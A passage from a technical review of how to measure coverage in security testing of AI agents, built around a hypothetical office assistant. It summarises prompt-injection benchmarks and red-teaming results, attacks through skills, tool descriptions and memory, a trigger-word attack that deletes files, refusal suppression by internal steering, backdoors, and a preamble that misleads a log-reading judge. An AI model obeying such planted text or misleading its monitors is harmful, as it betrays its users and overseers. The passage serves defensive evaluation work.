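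The agent must also be capable of the harm. In their AUTOPI experiments, Damianakis and Psounis gave the target each attacker's goal 50 times as a direct user request. They use the share of goals that the target completed at least once as a rough ceiling on what any injection could achieve. The office assistant's developer can run the same control by asking the assistant to send a contract to a test address. If the attachment tool is broken, this request will fail, and so would every hostile email.

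### One model call or the whole agent

Bazinska and colleagues' b3 benchmark avoids the problem of delivery by placing the attack directly in the model's context. The benchmark consists of threat snapshots, each of which freezes an agent at a single model call. A snapshot contains the full context the model would receive, a rule for inserting the attack into it, and a scoring function that rates the model's output from 0 to 1 by how far it achieves the attacker's objective. One call is enough because the model keeps nothing between calls. Since the attack is always in the context, a failed attack shows that the model resisted that text at that step.

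The benchmark has ten snapshots, each at three levels. The first level gives the model minimal security instructions. The second gives it stronger instructions and often a larger amount of harmless text to read. The third is the first level plus a check in which the same model judges the exchange.

Bazinska and colleagues collected attacks by turning the snapshots into a game. It produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded, and they kept the 210 that worked best across seven models. They then ran each of these attacks on 34 models, five times at each of the three levels of its snapshot, for 3,150 scored outputs per model. The 210 attacks had an average score of 0.56, against 0.18 for the weaker attacks they released to the public. A developer who finds that few of the public attacks succeed therefore has weaker evidence of security than the size of the set suggests.

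Versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025, did best. Reasoning before answering usually improved security, except in the smallest models. Larger models were not reliably safer. The best and worst models stayed much the same across the three levels, but the ranking changed with the kind of task. A model that does well overall may therefore be a poor choice for an agent that depends on the task the model handles worst.

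Snapshots and full-agent scenarios answer different questions:

| Question | Threat snapshot | Full-agent scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model resist text that it has received? | Yes, for one call | Only with a record that the text arrived |
| Would the attack reach the model? | No answer | Yes, for the route tested |
| Would the surrounding software block the action? | No answer | Yes, if the model attempts it |
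| Can testers compare many models cheaply? | Yes | Rarely, because each run needs the whole application |

Suppose the office assistant obeys a false note in 40% of snapshot tests, but its memory search returns the note in only 5% of the conversations where it could do harm. The second half of the attack then succeeds about 2% of the time. If the developer later improves the search so it returns the note in half of those conversations, the rate rises to 20%, although the model and its snapshot score haven't changed. Bazinska and colleagues acknowledge that a snapshot can't measure how likely an agent is to retrieve a poisoned document. The developer needs snapshots to choose a model and full scenarios to judge the assistant built on it.

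### What the oracle should examine

An agent's statements are poor evidence of its actions. *SEAM* (2026) found that agents that operate a computer often flag a harmful action when asked about it, but carry it out anyway. Asking the office assistant whether it would forward a contract to a stranger therefore doesn't show whether it would actually do so.

The log of the agent's actions is better evidence but can also be misleading. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, gave the same judge model different evidence about the same runs. One judge was given the log, which contained the agent's actions and final message. Another had no log but could inspect the files, accounts and other data the agent left behind. A third had both. The table gives the share of confirmed harms each judge found.

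| Evidence | File system (44 harms) | Browser (22 harms) | Desktop tasks (61 harms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | 68% | 23% | 67% |
| System state only | 89% | 95% | 64% |
| One judge with both | 91% | 91% | 69% |
| Either of the first two judges | 93% | 95% | 77% |

Across the file system and browser tests, the judge with the log found 53% of the harms, and the two separate judges between them found 94%. Harms that look like routine work don't stand out in the log. In a hypothetical example from Setia and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send a presentation to a group. The agent does so, and the log looks normal, but the group includes an outside address that only somebody who looks up the membership list would notice.

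The state judge also has limitations. It can't detect an attempt that changed nothing, and in one case it couldn't distinguish a deleted file from one that had never existed. An oracle for deletions therefore needs a copy of the state from before the attack.

Giving everything to one judge made it investigate less. On the desktop tasks it averaged 12.6 tool calls per run, against 24.1 for the judge that had no log. The gap in harms found was clear only on those tasks, since in the other two settings it was one or two cases. Two separate judges also cost more and raise more false alarms. On 86 harmless desktop runs, the log judge raised six and the pair raised 15. A person should probably check the cases where the two disagree.

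An attacker may also be able to influence a judge that reads the log. When Setia and colleagues added a preamble describing the agent's actions as authorised, without changing the actions themselves, the log judge caught one of six, down from four. The state judge caught all six with and without the preamble. The sample is too small to establish the preamble's effect on the log judge.

A fixed script doesn't have this weakness, but it finds only what its author expected. A script that checks one folder for a stolen file finds nothing if the agent saves the file elsewhere. A search of outgoing mail misses a contract sent out in a translation request. Setia and colleagues suggest running a model judge over a suite once to find the routes that scripts miss, then writing a lightweight fixed check for each one.

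The oracle should also record both whether the agent requested an action and whether the action took effect. If the office assistant asks to send a contract and the mail program returns an error, no contract leaks, but the model has still obeyed the attacker. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) points out that AgentDojo grades the state after the agent's actions, while the medical benchmark MedAgentBench grades a change to a record from the agent's request, without reading the record back.

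The reverse case is easier to overlook. As an advisory in SC Media explains, a model may refuse a malicious request while the system around it would have allowed the action. There are four possibilities:

| | Access control blocks the action | Access control allows the action |
|---|---|---|
| Model refuses | Two barriers hold | Only the model prevents the breach |
| Model obeys | Only the access control prevents the breach | Breach |

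If the model refuses an attack, the request never reaches the access control, so the tester can't tell which cell of the top row applies. To find out, the tester can bypass the model and send the forbidden request straight to the mail program with the assistant's own credentials. This takes minutes for the office assistant, and the result doesn't depend on how an attack is worded or on chance.

*Claw-Eval* (2026) combines most of this evidence. It grades an agent from the log of its actions, the requests that outside services recorded, and a snapshot of the final state. It adds the grading scripts only after the agent has finished, so the agent can't read or alter them. Finally, the tester should check the oracle by causing the breach on purpose. If the tester sends a contract to an outside address by hand and the oracle doesn't detect it, none of the passes it has recorded can be trusted.

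### Depth within a class

A test can have all six parts and a sound oracle and still use an attack that was never going to work. In January 2025, CAISI published an early demonstration that added three attack goals to the AgentDojo benchmark and tested the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on user tasks the team held back during development. The team developed the attacks in the office workspace setting, but they also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings.

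CAISI also repeated its attacks, and the average success rate across five attack goals rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. As with Gray Swan's repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, the rise was smaller than independent attempts would produce, so some goals must have stayed hard despite repeated attempts. The average also combined goals of very different severity, from sending a harmless email to running a malicious script, which had one of the higher success rates. CAISI therefore recommends reporting each goal separately.

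Those percentages describe a model that developers replaced long ago, but a later competition shows that persistent attackers could still break much stronger models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models from 2025. They succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. CAISI, which took part in the analysis, stresses in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that the models differed sharply and that more capable models were not always safer.

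Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of attempts) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). But at least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. A suite that made only a handful of attempts per scenario would probably have missed most of the weaknesses in Opus 4.5.

The oracle also affected these rates. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply met the remaining criteria in only about half of those. The 16% is the relevant figure for a developer who cares about leaked contracts, because a leak does damage even if the employee notices it. However, the participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to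 aim for, and a stranger usually wouldn't have either advantage.

Dziemian and colleagues then replayed successful attacks on other models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others, while none of the attacks from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A module that reuses attacks on weak models can therefore report many passes for a strong model without testing it much. Attacks also failed fairly often when replayed on the model they had originally beaten, so one failed replay doesn't show that a developer has fixed the weakness.

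The tests should vary the entry route as well as the wording. In the runs that Zhou, Ke and colleagues could use for this comparison, instructions hidden in otherwise normal content succeeded 99% of the time when they came in an installed skill (a bundle of instructions and scripts for the agent), but only 47% of the time when they came from a tool server. Testing only through the tool server would have missed how vulnerable the agents were through skills.

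Attacks should also adapt to whatever defence the developer adds. Damianakis and Psounis took attacks that had worked on an undefended model and replayed them unchanged, once against each of three defences. Between 2.6% and 8.3% succeeded again. They treat these figures as a lower bound, because an attacker who saw an attack fail would try something else.

### Three rules for counting a class

Testers use the word "covered" in at least three ways. The loosest rule counts a class as covered if a suite contains any test for it. Bazinska and colleagues use the word this way when they write that their ten snapshots cover both entry routes and all six attacker objectives. Their claim is accurate, but each snapshot tests only one pair of route and objective, so ten snapshots can't include all twelve pairs. The rule also treats a class with one snapshot the same as a class with five. It is useful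 for finding classes that a suite omits entirely. But under this rule, the memory poisoning module would have counted as coverage even though the assistant never opened its emails.

A stricter rule sets a minimum number of cases or methods. Zhou, Ke and colleagues chart success rates for combinations of route, technique and harm, and outline only those with at least four cases from three different tasks. Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and a tester can meet it with near-copies of one attack, but it prevents a single lucky or unlucky case from representing a whole class.

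Under the third rule, a class counts as covered only when at least one attack in it succeeds. ASPIRE applies this rule to its combinations of harm, method and location, and Damianakis and Psounis apply it to the ways of wording an injection. They compared attackers on AgentDojo against two models, the open Qwen3.6-35B and the much more robust Claude Haiku 5.5. The table shows how many of PIAtlas's six classes of wording, and of the 34 techniques within them, appear in each attacker's successful attacks.

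| Attacker | Qwen: classes | Qwen: techniques | Haiku: classes | Haiku: techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOPI, full sweep | 6 | 31 | 5 | 9 |
| Climbing the Hill | 6 | 21 | 4 | 7 |
| PIMiner | 6 | 22 | 2 | 4 |
| AutoDojo | 5 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| AgentDojo's fixed template | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

AUTOPI's technique count fell from 31 on Qwen to nine on Haiku, mainly because Haiku is harder to attack. AUTOPI broke only six of 97 scenarios on Haiku, which limited how many techniques could appear. Damianakis and Psounis also used fewer scenarios and a stricter labelling rule for Haiku. But the number of classes also ranges from one to five among the adaptive attackers on Haiku, and because they share a target, that difference comes from the attackers and their budgets. AutoDojo had 30 attempts per scenario, while AUTOPI had up to 529. A reader who sees only "one of six classes covered" can't tell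 whether the target was strong or the attacker was weak.

The last row shows another problem with counting classes. AgentDojo's template is a single text that combines techniques from three classes, so it scores three on both models, although it broke 98 scenarios on Qwen and only four on Haiku. On Haiku it also scores higher than PIMiner, which broke five scenarios.

Researchers disagree about whether high coverage is good. Dziemian and colleagues also use "coverage" for the share of scenarios with at least one successful attack, and the safest model in their results, Opus 4.5, has the lowest coverage, at 35%. For Damianakis and Psounis, high coverage indicates a good attacker. If a developer used the third rule for a test suite, the suite's coverage would fall as the agent became more secure.

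The solution is to report how many classes and methods the suite validly attempted and how many succeeded. AUTOPI's sweep worked through all 132 of PIAtlas's sub-techniques in every Haiku scenario that it failed to break, and ten of them appear among its successes. "132 attempted, ten successful" is far more informative than "ten covered", but the first figure would need correcting because the model that writes AUTOPI's attacks sometimes produces a different technique from the one it was asked for. The count of attempts should therefore be based on labels of the finished attacks, but Damianakis and Psounis labelled only the successful ones.

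For the office assistant, a report on three modules might look like this, with invented figures:

| Module | Runs | Confirmed arrivals | Breaches | Methods attempted | Methods that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | 300 | 280 | 7 | 12 | 2 |
| Memory poisoning | 120 | 30 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Injection in pasted text | 60 | 60 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The memory module had no breaches in 120 runs, but only 30 of those runs delivered the attack. The upper limit on the success rate is therefore 10%, rather than the 2.5% it would be if all 120 attacks had arrived, and the developer should fix the delivery before adding more attacks. In the pasted-text module, every attack arrived, but all 60 used the same method. If the attacker in the first module also adapted to the assistant's responses, indirect prompt injection is the only one of the three classes that the developer should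 count as covered, even though it has the worst results.

A covered class can still be insecure. The seven breaches confirm the doubt about indirect prompt injection, so the developer can't count that doubt as removed until they fix the assistant and it passes the module again. With ten relevant classes, coverage is now one in ten, but the developer has still removed none of the ten identified doubts (0|10).

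## What published benchmarks and developers' tests leave out

If public benchmarks contain the right attacks, they could save the office assistant's developer some of the work of building the missing modules. Iyer and colleagues compared six well-known benchmarks with their matrix of attack targets and techniques, and Chu compared ten with a grid of agent layers and delays. Both found large gaps, though some of the gaps result from their choice of benchmarks.

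### Six benchmarks and 24 cells

Iyer and colleagues began with three benchmarks. HarmBench tests whether 18 attack methods can get a model to produce any of 510 kinds of harmful behaviour. InjecAgent contains 1,054 cases of indirect prompt injection against models with tools, and AgentDojo contains the 629 cases described earlier. They then added three sets of jailbreak tests (AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT) to see whether the result would change.

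They read each benchmark's documentation, listed its attack methods, matched each method to one of the 507 narrow categories drawn from their 932 papers, and looked up that category's cell. A cell counts as fully covered if a benchmark has at least five methods in it or a whole suite for it, and as partly covered if it has one to four. The cases in InjecAgent and AgentDojo don't correspond to single categories, so for these two benchmarks they chose the column by the entry route and the row by the attacker's goal.

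| Target | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bypass | HarmBench (partly) | HarmBench | HarmBench | HarmBench (partly) | – | – |
| Hijacking | – | – | – | – | InjecAgent, AgentDojo | – |
| Exfiltration | – | – | – | – | InjecAgent, AgentDojo | – |
| Disruption | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The three main benchmarks cover at most 6 of 24 cells, or 25%. The other three add no coverage because all their attacks fall into cells that HarmBench already covers.

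Of the three main benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells, and HarmBench shares no cells with either. The claim by Iyer and colleagues that the three have no overlapping cells is therefore true only of HarmBench compared with the other two. A developer who runs InjecAgent after AgentDojo gets more attacks of the same kind but covers no new cell.

The empty cells include the whole row for service disruption and the whole column for attacks through the model's internals, yet published attacks in both areas work well. One attack, which makes models produce up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens, worked on nine leading models. Another, ThinkTrap, cut a service to 1% of its normal capacity with five requests a minute. CatAttack appends a fixed, irrelevant text to a question. It tripled the error rate of reasoning models, and the same three texts worked on several models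 without adjustment.

Attacks on a model's internals change its calculations while it runs. In one experiment, adding a chosen direction to the internal activity of Vicuna-7B, a small open model, cut its refusal rate for harmful requests from 82% to 2%. Another attack, which suppresses the words a model would use to refuse, isn't part of AdvBench, but it succeeded on 96% of that benchmark's harmful requests. GCG, a search for adversarial strings that several of the benchmarks include, succeeded on 69%.

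A stranger who can only email the office assistant can't do either of these things, because both require some control over how the model runs. However, one attack in the same column needs only text. Some companies save money with a router, a program that sends easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. A short string at the start of a question can make the router choose the expensive model almost every time. On one commercial service, this raised costs up to eightfold.

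### Counting cells or counting categories

Iyer and colleagues also report that the same benchmarks cover about 80% of the matrix if each cell counts in proportion to the narrow categories it contains. Both figures come from one formula:

coverage = Σ w(c) k(c) / Σ w(c)

Here k(c) is 1 if at least one benchmark tests cell c and 0 if none does, and w(c) is the cell's weight.

| Weight of a cell | Fully or partly covered | Fully covered only |
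|---|---|---|
| The same for every cell | 6 of 24 (25%) | 4 of 24 (17%) |
| Number of narrow categories in it | 409 of 507 (81%) | 278 of 507 (55%) |

Benchmarks exist for 25% of the cells, which are combinations of target and technique. Those cells contain 81% of the categories in the research literature, but a benchmark can touch a cell without testing every category in it. HarmBench's four cells, for example, contain 364 categories, and its 18 methods can match at most 18 of them, or about 5%.

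Iyer and colleagues prefer to measure coverage by counting cells rather than categories. The number of categories in a cell partly reflects how much researchers have written about it, so weighting by category gives benchmarks more credit for testing what researchers already study most. Safety bypass has 377 categories and service disruption has 27, but service disruption can still leave a company with a runaway usage bill, a risk HarmBench does not test.

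That is a good argument against counting categories, but it does little to justify giving every cell the same weight, which is also an assumption about risk. Hijacking through planted text, the best-known attack on agents, has 45 categories and disruption through images or sound has none, yet each counts as one cell in 24.

The percentage also depends on how the techniques and targets are divided. If Iyer and colleagues had merged their six techniques into one, the benchmarks would cover three of four targets, or 75%. Splitting rows or columns can also raise the figure, although they write that it can only lower it. If they split safety bypass into harmful text and harmful code, and HarmBench tested both with all four of its techniques, coverage would rise to 10 of 30 cells, or 33%. None of these changes would add a test for service disruption to the six benchmarks, so the list of empty cells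 is more reliable than any percentage.

For a particular agent, it makes sense to weight each cell by the loss the developer expects from it. Most attacks by strangers on the office assistant fall in the indirect injection column, where the benchmarks cover two of four cells and 45 of 49 categories. The covered cells include the theft of a $500,000 contract. One of the uncovered cells is disruption, where the spending cap limits the loss to $1,000. Weighted by expected loss, the benchmarks cover nearly all of that column for this developer.

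But the matrix leaves out the assistant's memory and the time between an attack and its harm. The poisoned email from earlier, which does its damage three weeks later, falls in a "covered" cell even though no AgentDojo test lasts longer than one conversation.

### Attacks that wait

Chu's grid records time, and none of the ten benchmarks in the survey, published between 2023 and 2025, tests attacks that build across conversations, attacks that lie dormant in the model, or a gradual drift in behaviour. Chu concludes that nobody can measure whether defences against such attacks are improving. The available evidence also doesn't distinguish defences that claim to stop these attacks from those that don't.

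Three of Chu's ten benchmarks are also among the six that Iyer and colleagues audited, so the two audits together examined 13. One of Chu's ten, AgentBench, measures how well agents complete ordinary tasks and contains no attacks.

The finding about dormant attacks is too strong if it refers to all benchmarks. Chu's own survey counts BackdoorLLM, a 2025 benchmark with eight ways of planting a backdoor in a model, as work on dormant attacks. The list of ten omits BackdoorLLM, perhaps because it tests models and not agents. Chu names no similar exception for attacks that build up across conversations, which matter more for the office assistant.

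Chu also found that 7 of the 28 combinations of layer and time had no published defence:

| Layer | Time classes without a defence | Papers in those combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | Later in a session, across sessions, dormant or drifting | 9, 4 and 6 |
| Tool execution | Dormant or drifting | 3 |
| Coordination | Dormant or drifting | 1 |
| Ecosystem | Across sessions, dormant or drifting | 1 and 0 |

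Chu's text reports documented attacks in three of the seven classes, which is too low. By the survey's own counts, six classes contain papers. Not all of those papers describe attacks, but the foundation layer's dormant class, which isn't one of Chu's three, includes both BackdoorLLM and an attack on individual neurons that survives safety training.

"No published defence" may also be too strong in places. Chu sorted defences into 15 classes and recorded which combinations each class is claimed to protect. Elsewhere, the survey describes a detector that recognised known sleeper agents (models trained to misbehave when they see a trigger) with 92.5% accuracy. Chu discusses this detector under the cognitive layer, but classifying it one layer down would close one of the seven gaps.

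The other 21 combinations aren't necessarily safe either. Chu counts the protection claimed for each defence rather than how well it works, and calls the result an upper bound. In some combinations, the only defence is a person who approves each action.

### How the choice of benchmarks matters

Chu's audit relies on the same single-person coding as the grid. The search ended in April 2026 and mostly excluded conference talks, company advisories and red-team reports, where practitioners often publish first.

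The agreement between Iyer and colleagues' two experts does not cover the manual mapping of benchmarks to cells, which produced the 25%. Iyer and colleagues took all their papers from one English-language database. Another survey cites 26 attack papers that belong in that database, but it contained only eight of them. The missing papers probably did little harm to the matrix, because the techniques in the other 18 also appear in papers that the database does contain.

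The selection of benchmarks matters more. All six date from 2023 or 2024, and four of them test jailbreaks. Including more tests could only reduce the number of empty cells, so the 18 found in the audit are an upper bound on the gap. Iyer and colleagues acknowledge that private test suites may cover more cells, but they wrongly infer from this that their audit gives a lower bound.

Including four other benchmarks would change the figure. Two of them, AgentHarm and ARE, are on Chu's list. AgentHarm asks agents directly to carry out harmful tasks, and ARE hides attacks in the pixels of web pages. Iyer and colleagues cite the third, BenchOverflow, as a source of attacks in their own evidence on service disruption, although its full title describes it as a measurement of excessive output. The fourth is DTap, a large platform. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026)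 gives an example in which text hidden in an image gets an agent to send saved passwords to an attacker.

| Benchmark | Cell it would add | Narrow categories there |
|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Hijacking, instructional | 9 |
| ARE | Hijacking, cross-modal | 8 |
| BenchOverflow | Disruption, instructional | 13 |
| DTap | Exfiltration, cross-modal | 0 |

With these four, coverage rises from 6 of 24 cells (25%) to 10 (42%). Weighted by category, it rises only from 81% to 87%. A stricter mapping might count some of the four cells as only partly covered, since a single example isn't a full test suite. Even so, the 25% figure describes the six benchmarks Iyer and colleagues chose better than it describes the field.

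### What newer benchmarks add

DTap is much broader than AgentDojo. It simulates more than 50 applications in 14 domains, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal, and has 3,876 attack tasks, each with a check on what changed in the simulated applications. The attacks arrive through the user's request, tool descriptions, installed skills or outside content such as emails. Chen and colleagues derived the attackers' goals from more than 60 real policies and regulations, which should make the goals less dependent on which attacks were in the news.

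The most resistant agent tested, Claude Code, still did what the attacker wanted in about a quarter of tests. Google's agent kit was the most vulnerable to attacks by third parties, at 55.7%. The models behind these agents included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. Both the model and the software around it affect the result. The comparison between attack routes is more useful for deciding what a test suite must cover. Attacks through skills and tool descriptions succeeded more often than attacks through outside content, the only route in AgentDojo.

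One DTap attack also comes close to Chu's dormant class. The attacker puts a destructive command in a skill and adds an instruction to a tool description telling the agent to run that skill whenever a made-up word appears. Nothing happens until an email containing the word arrives, and then the agent deletes the user's files. This tests whether an agent acts on a trigger, but it doesn't test for a backdoored model, because the trigger is planted in the agent's components and not in the model's weights.

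Other benchmarks narrow particular gaps:

- **Tool servers.** Chu describes three benchmarks from 2026 for attacks through MCP servers, none of them among the ten. One of these, MCP-SafetyBench, has 14 categories of attack. The office assistant's developer could probably adapt some of them for the malicious tool server module.
- **Several agents.** Colosseum, which is on Chu's list, looks for secret cooperation between agents, and GreyZone's Clawith scenario tests whether one agent can get a secret out of another.
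- **Availability.** The b3 benchmark includes denial of service among its six attacker objectives. Each of its tests covers a single model call, though, so it can't measure what an agent spends when an attack keeps it calling tools for an hour.
- **Memory.** b3 also allows for attacks that arrive through a memory entry, but a single model call can't show whether the agent would have stored the false note or found it again weeks later.

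The last of these gaps is the most serious for the office assistant, because only a test that covers both conversations shows whether the whole attack works.

### What developers report about their own models

Model developers also test their own models and publish some of the results in system cards. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) summarises its agent tests under three headings: malicious use of coding and computer-use agents, influence operations that an agent runs by itself, and resistance to prompt injection. Anthropic's cards for Opus 5 (July) and Mythos 5.1 (September) use the same three headings.

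In the tests under the first two headings, the person giving the instructions wants to do harm. The office assistant's user is an employee whom an attacker wants to rob, so only the prompt injection tests apply. Mythos 5.1 did better than any earlier Claude model on an outside benchmark of indirect injection. Tests of malicious use still belong in the matrix, under hijacking by direct instruction, a cell that Iyer and colleagues found empty in the public benchmarks.

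thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the November card for Mythos 5.2 has a section on the model's tendency to publish harmful content to public package registries, from which programmers install other people's code. That test covers whether an agent might be the source of a supply chain attack, but the office assistant's developer needs to know how an agent behaves as the target of one.

OpenAI reports some of its results separately for each attack route. According to the security company NeuralTrust, the card for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's strongest model in June 2026, gave a robustness score of 1.000 for prompt injection through connectors, which link the model to outside services, and 0.910 for prompt injection through function calling. A developer whose agent relies on function calling would learn little from the perfect score. For the later GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's safety overview reports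 safer handling of harmful requests to agents, such as help with fraud or with planning a violent attack, which again concerns misuse by the user.

Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon, the source of the earlier comparison between a general attacker and one limited to turn injection, divides its results by technique. The three companies' figures are therefore hard to compare. They show how one model does on one route and how another does against one technique, but not which model would be safer in the office assistant.

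Anthropic's three headings don't include memory poisoning, attacks between agents or attacks that run up costs. Anthropic may have tested these without publishing the results, or published them under a broader heading. For example, an attack that plants a false note in memory could reasonably count as prompt injection.

Cards also change after release. OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card on June 26 and added more prompt injection results on August 3. The update reported a failure rate of about 0.05% on direct attacks from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, and higher rates for attacks through tools and outside content (TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026)). A reader in July would have had to mark those tests "not reported", though OpenAI may have run them either before or after the release.

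The card for GPT-6 Astra has also changed several times. In September OpenAI replaced some of its alignment tests with newer versions, added an appendix on its always-on agents, called "dots", and corrected some health results after finding that it had set up the test wrongly. Comparisons between cards should record the date of each version used.

"Not reported" therefore needs a different mark from "not tested". Neither gives the office assistant's developer any evidence, so the doubt remains in both cases. But when a result is "not reported", the developer can ask the company whether it tested the class, and shouldn't count the gap against the model in the meantime. If the company says it did, the developer still needs to know the attacker's limits and the number of attempts.

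### Why the gaps persist

Iyer and colleagues suggest that designers are drawn to the most visible attacks. Their evidence is that three separately designed benchmarks cover the same small part of the matrix. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because they chose the three as the largest public suites for jailbreaks and for agents with tools. But research as a whole does concentrate on a few kinds of attack. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviews 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. About 66% of them concern what the agent takes in, such as prompt injection and jailbreaks, and only 4.7% (four papers) concern what it does, such as misusing tools or escaping a sandbox.

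Some of that imbalance comes from how the surveys label attacks. Chu puts 19% of the survey's entries in the tool execution layer, about four times the share that Hossain and colleagues give to actions, mainly because Chu counts indirect prompt injection there. The two surveys agree more closely on slow and dormant attacks on the coordination, ecosystem and governance layers, which make up six of the 28 combinations in Chu's grid but receive only 6% of the entries.

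Attention is slowly shifting from safety bypass towards hijacking. Between late 2023 and early 2026, safety bypass fell from 92% to 74% of the distinct attacks in Iyer and colleagues' data, while hijacking grew from 5% to 16%. Benchmarks probably lag behind because a new defence is easier to compare with old ones on a test that everybody has already used. This is partly why AgentDojo has stayed in use for so long.

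More attention wouldn't close every gap. Iyer and colleagues distinguish between gaps that designers can close by adding attacks to an existing benchmark and gaps that require measurements the benchmark can't make. CAISI's extra attack goals for AgentDojo were an addition of the first kind. Several of the missing classes need more than that:

| Class | What a test has to measure or control |
|---|---|
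| Attacks that run up costs | Tokens, time and money with and without the attack, and whether the answer is still correct |
| Memory poisoning | Several conversations with the same memory, and a comparison run without the false note |
| Hidden backdoors | A model whose trigger the tester knows |
| Attacks on model internals | Access to the model's weights or internal activity |

All six benchmarks that Iyer and colleagues mapped score what the model says or does, so they don't detect attacks on costs. Suppose the office assistant normally spends five cents on each summary of the inbox, nearly all of it on reasoning. A hostile email that multiplies the reasoning by 46 raises the cost to about $2.30 per summary, even though every summary is still correct and no contract leaks. If the email stays in the inbox and affects every summary, the assistant reaches its $1,000 cap after about 435 summaries.

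Iyer and colleagues sketch what a benchmark for such attacks would need. In the category that combines disruption with plain instructions, they found 37 distinct attacks in 25 papers. They sorted these into attacks that exhaust computing power, attacks that make the model worse at its task, and attacks that waste resources or falsely trigger its safeguards. The benchmark would also have to state how many requests the attacker can send per minute and how much load the defender can handle. Otherwise, enough ordinary requests would count as a successful attack.

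Memory tests need many conversations per case. Chu recommends at least five changes of session between planting an attack and looking for its effect, which means at least six conversations. Running AgentDojo's 629 cases this way, and again without the planted attack for comparison, would take at least 7,548 conversations. Memory tests also have to score the agent's later behaviour. Chu cites an attack that got false notes into memory in 98.2% of attempts, but that figure doesn't measure how often a stored note went on to cause harm.

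Backdoors are even harder to test for. With a benchmark such as BackdoorLLM, researchers can plant a trigger and check whether a detector finds it. The office assistant's developer doesn't know whether the finished model has a trigger, and can't try every word or date that might be one. A better benchmark would help researchers compare detectors, but the developer would still need a detector that works on unknown triggers.

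Broad coverage is also expensive. DTap took 17 specialists 20 months and more than 16,000 hours of work, plus $120,000 in model usage fees. Few groups can afford that, and those that can will want to build something that suits many different agents. The office assistant's developer has a smaller job, because a first memory test needs one mailbox, one hostile email and two conversations.

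## Finding untested parts of one agent

The office assistant's three test modules made 480 runs in total. Even if every run had delivered its attack, the assistant might never have booked a trip or translated a document in any of them. A list of vulnerability classes can't reveal this because it describes attacks, not the assistant's parts. To find such gaps, the developer has to record what the assistant does during the tests and compare that with everything the assistant can do.

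### Five measures of what the tests exercise

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines five measures of how much of an agent a test suite exercises, all derived from traces. A trace is a step-by-step record of one run, with each action, any tool the agent called, the output and the cost.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Tools | tools called ÷ tools available |
| Paths | distinct paths seen ÷ estimated number of possible paths |
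| States | 1 − e^(−n/λ), where n is the number of distinct states reached and λ the number expected |
| Boundaries | extreme values tried ÷ extreme values listed |
| Models | models tested ÷ models the agent is meant to run on |

Suppose the traces show that the office assistant used only five of its nine tools during the tests: those for reading email, sending email, searching the web, storing notes, and retrieving notes. Tool coverage is then 5/9, or 56%, and the developer knows which four tools are untested.

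A path is the sequence of actions and tools in a run. Nobody can count all the paths an agent might take, so Bhardwaj borrows a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area:

estimated paths = d + f₁² / (2f₂)

Here d is the number of distinct paths seen so far, f₁ the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. If the 480 runs produced 40 distinct paths, 18 of them once and nine twice, the estimated total is 58 and path coverage is 69%. If the next run takes a new path, the estimate rises to about 61 and coverage drops to 67%, even though the suite now exercises more of the agent. Bhardwaj acknowledges that such drops can happen. A bigger problem for security is that the formula extrapolates from the paths existing tests produce, while an attacker may push the agent onto paths those tests would almost never reach.

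A state combines the agent's position in its workflow with its variables and recent conversation. Text can vary endlessly, so the tester has to group states into kinds and guess how many kinds to expect (λ). A suite that reaches exactly λ kinds scores only 63%. A suite that reaches 50 kinds scores 39% if λ is 100 and 86% if λ is 25. The grouping matters more than the score, though. If the grouping ignores the contents of the agent's memory, an agent with a false note stored there counts as in the same state as one without.

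Boundaries are extreme values of a tool's settings, such as an empty list of recipients or the largest permitted attachment. A security tester should also count changes of authority as boundaries, such as sending to an email address outside the company. Model coverage matters if the assistant switches to a cheaper model during outages. If the developer has tested only the main model, model coverage is 50%, since only one of the two models has been tested.

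Bhardwaj also combines the five measures into one score, their geometric mean, so a zero on any measure makes the score zero. The separate lists of what is missing are more useful for finding gaps.

### What a tool call proves

The developer could raise tool coverage from 56% to 100% in a few minutes by asking the assistant to delete a newsletter, move a meeting, book a train and translate a sentence, none of which involves an attack. Bhardwaj points out that one trivial call counts as much toward tool coverage as many varied ones, and relies on boundary coverage to compensate, but extreme values aren't necessarily hostile.

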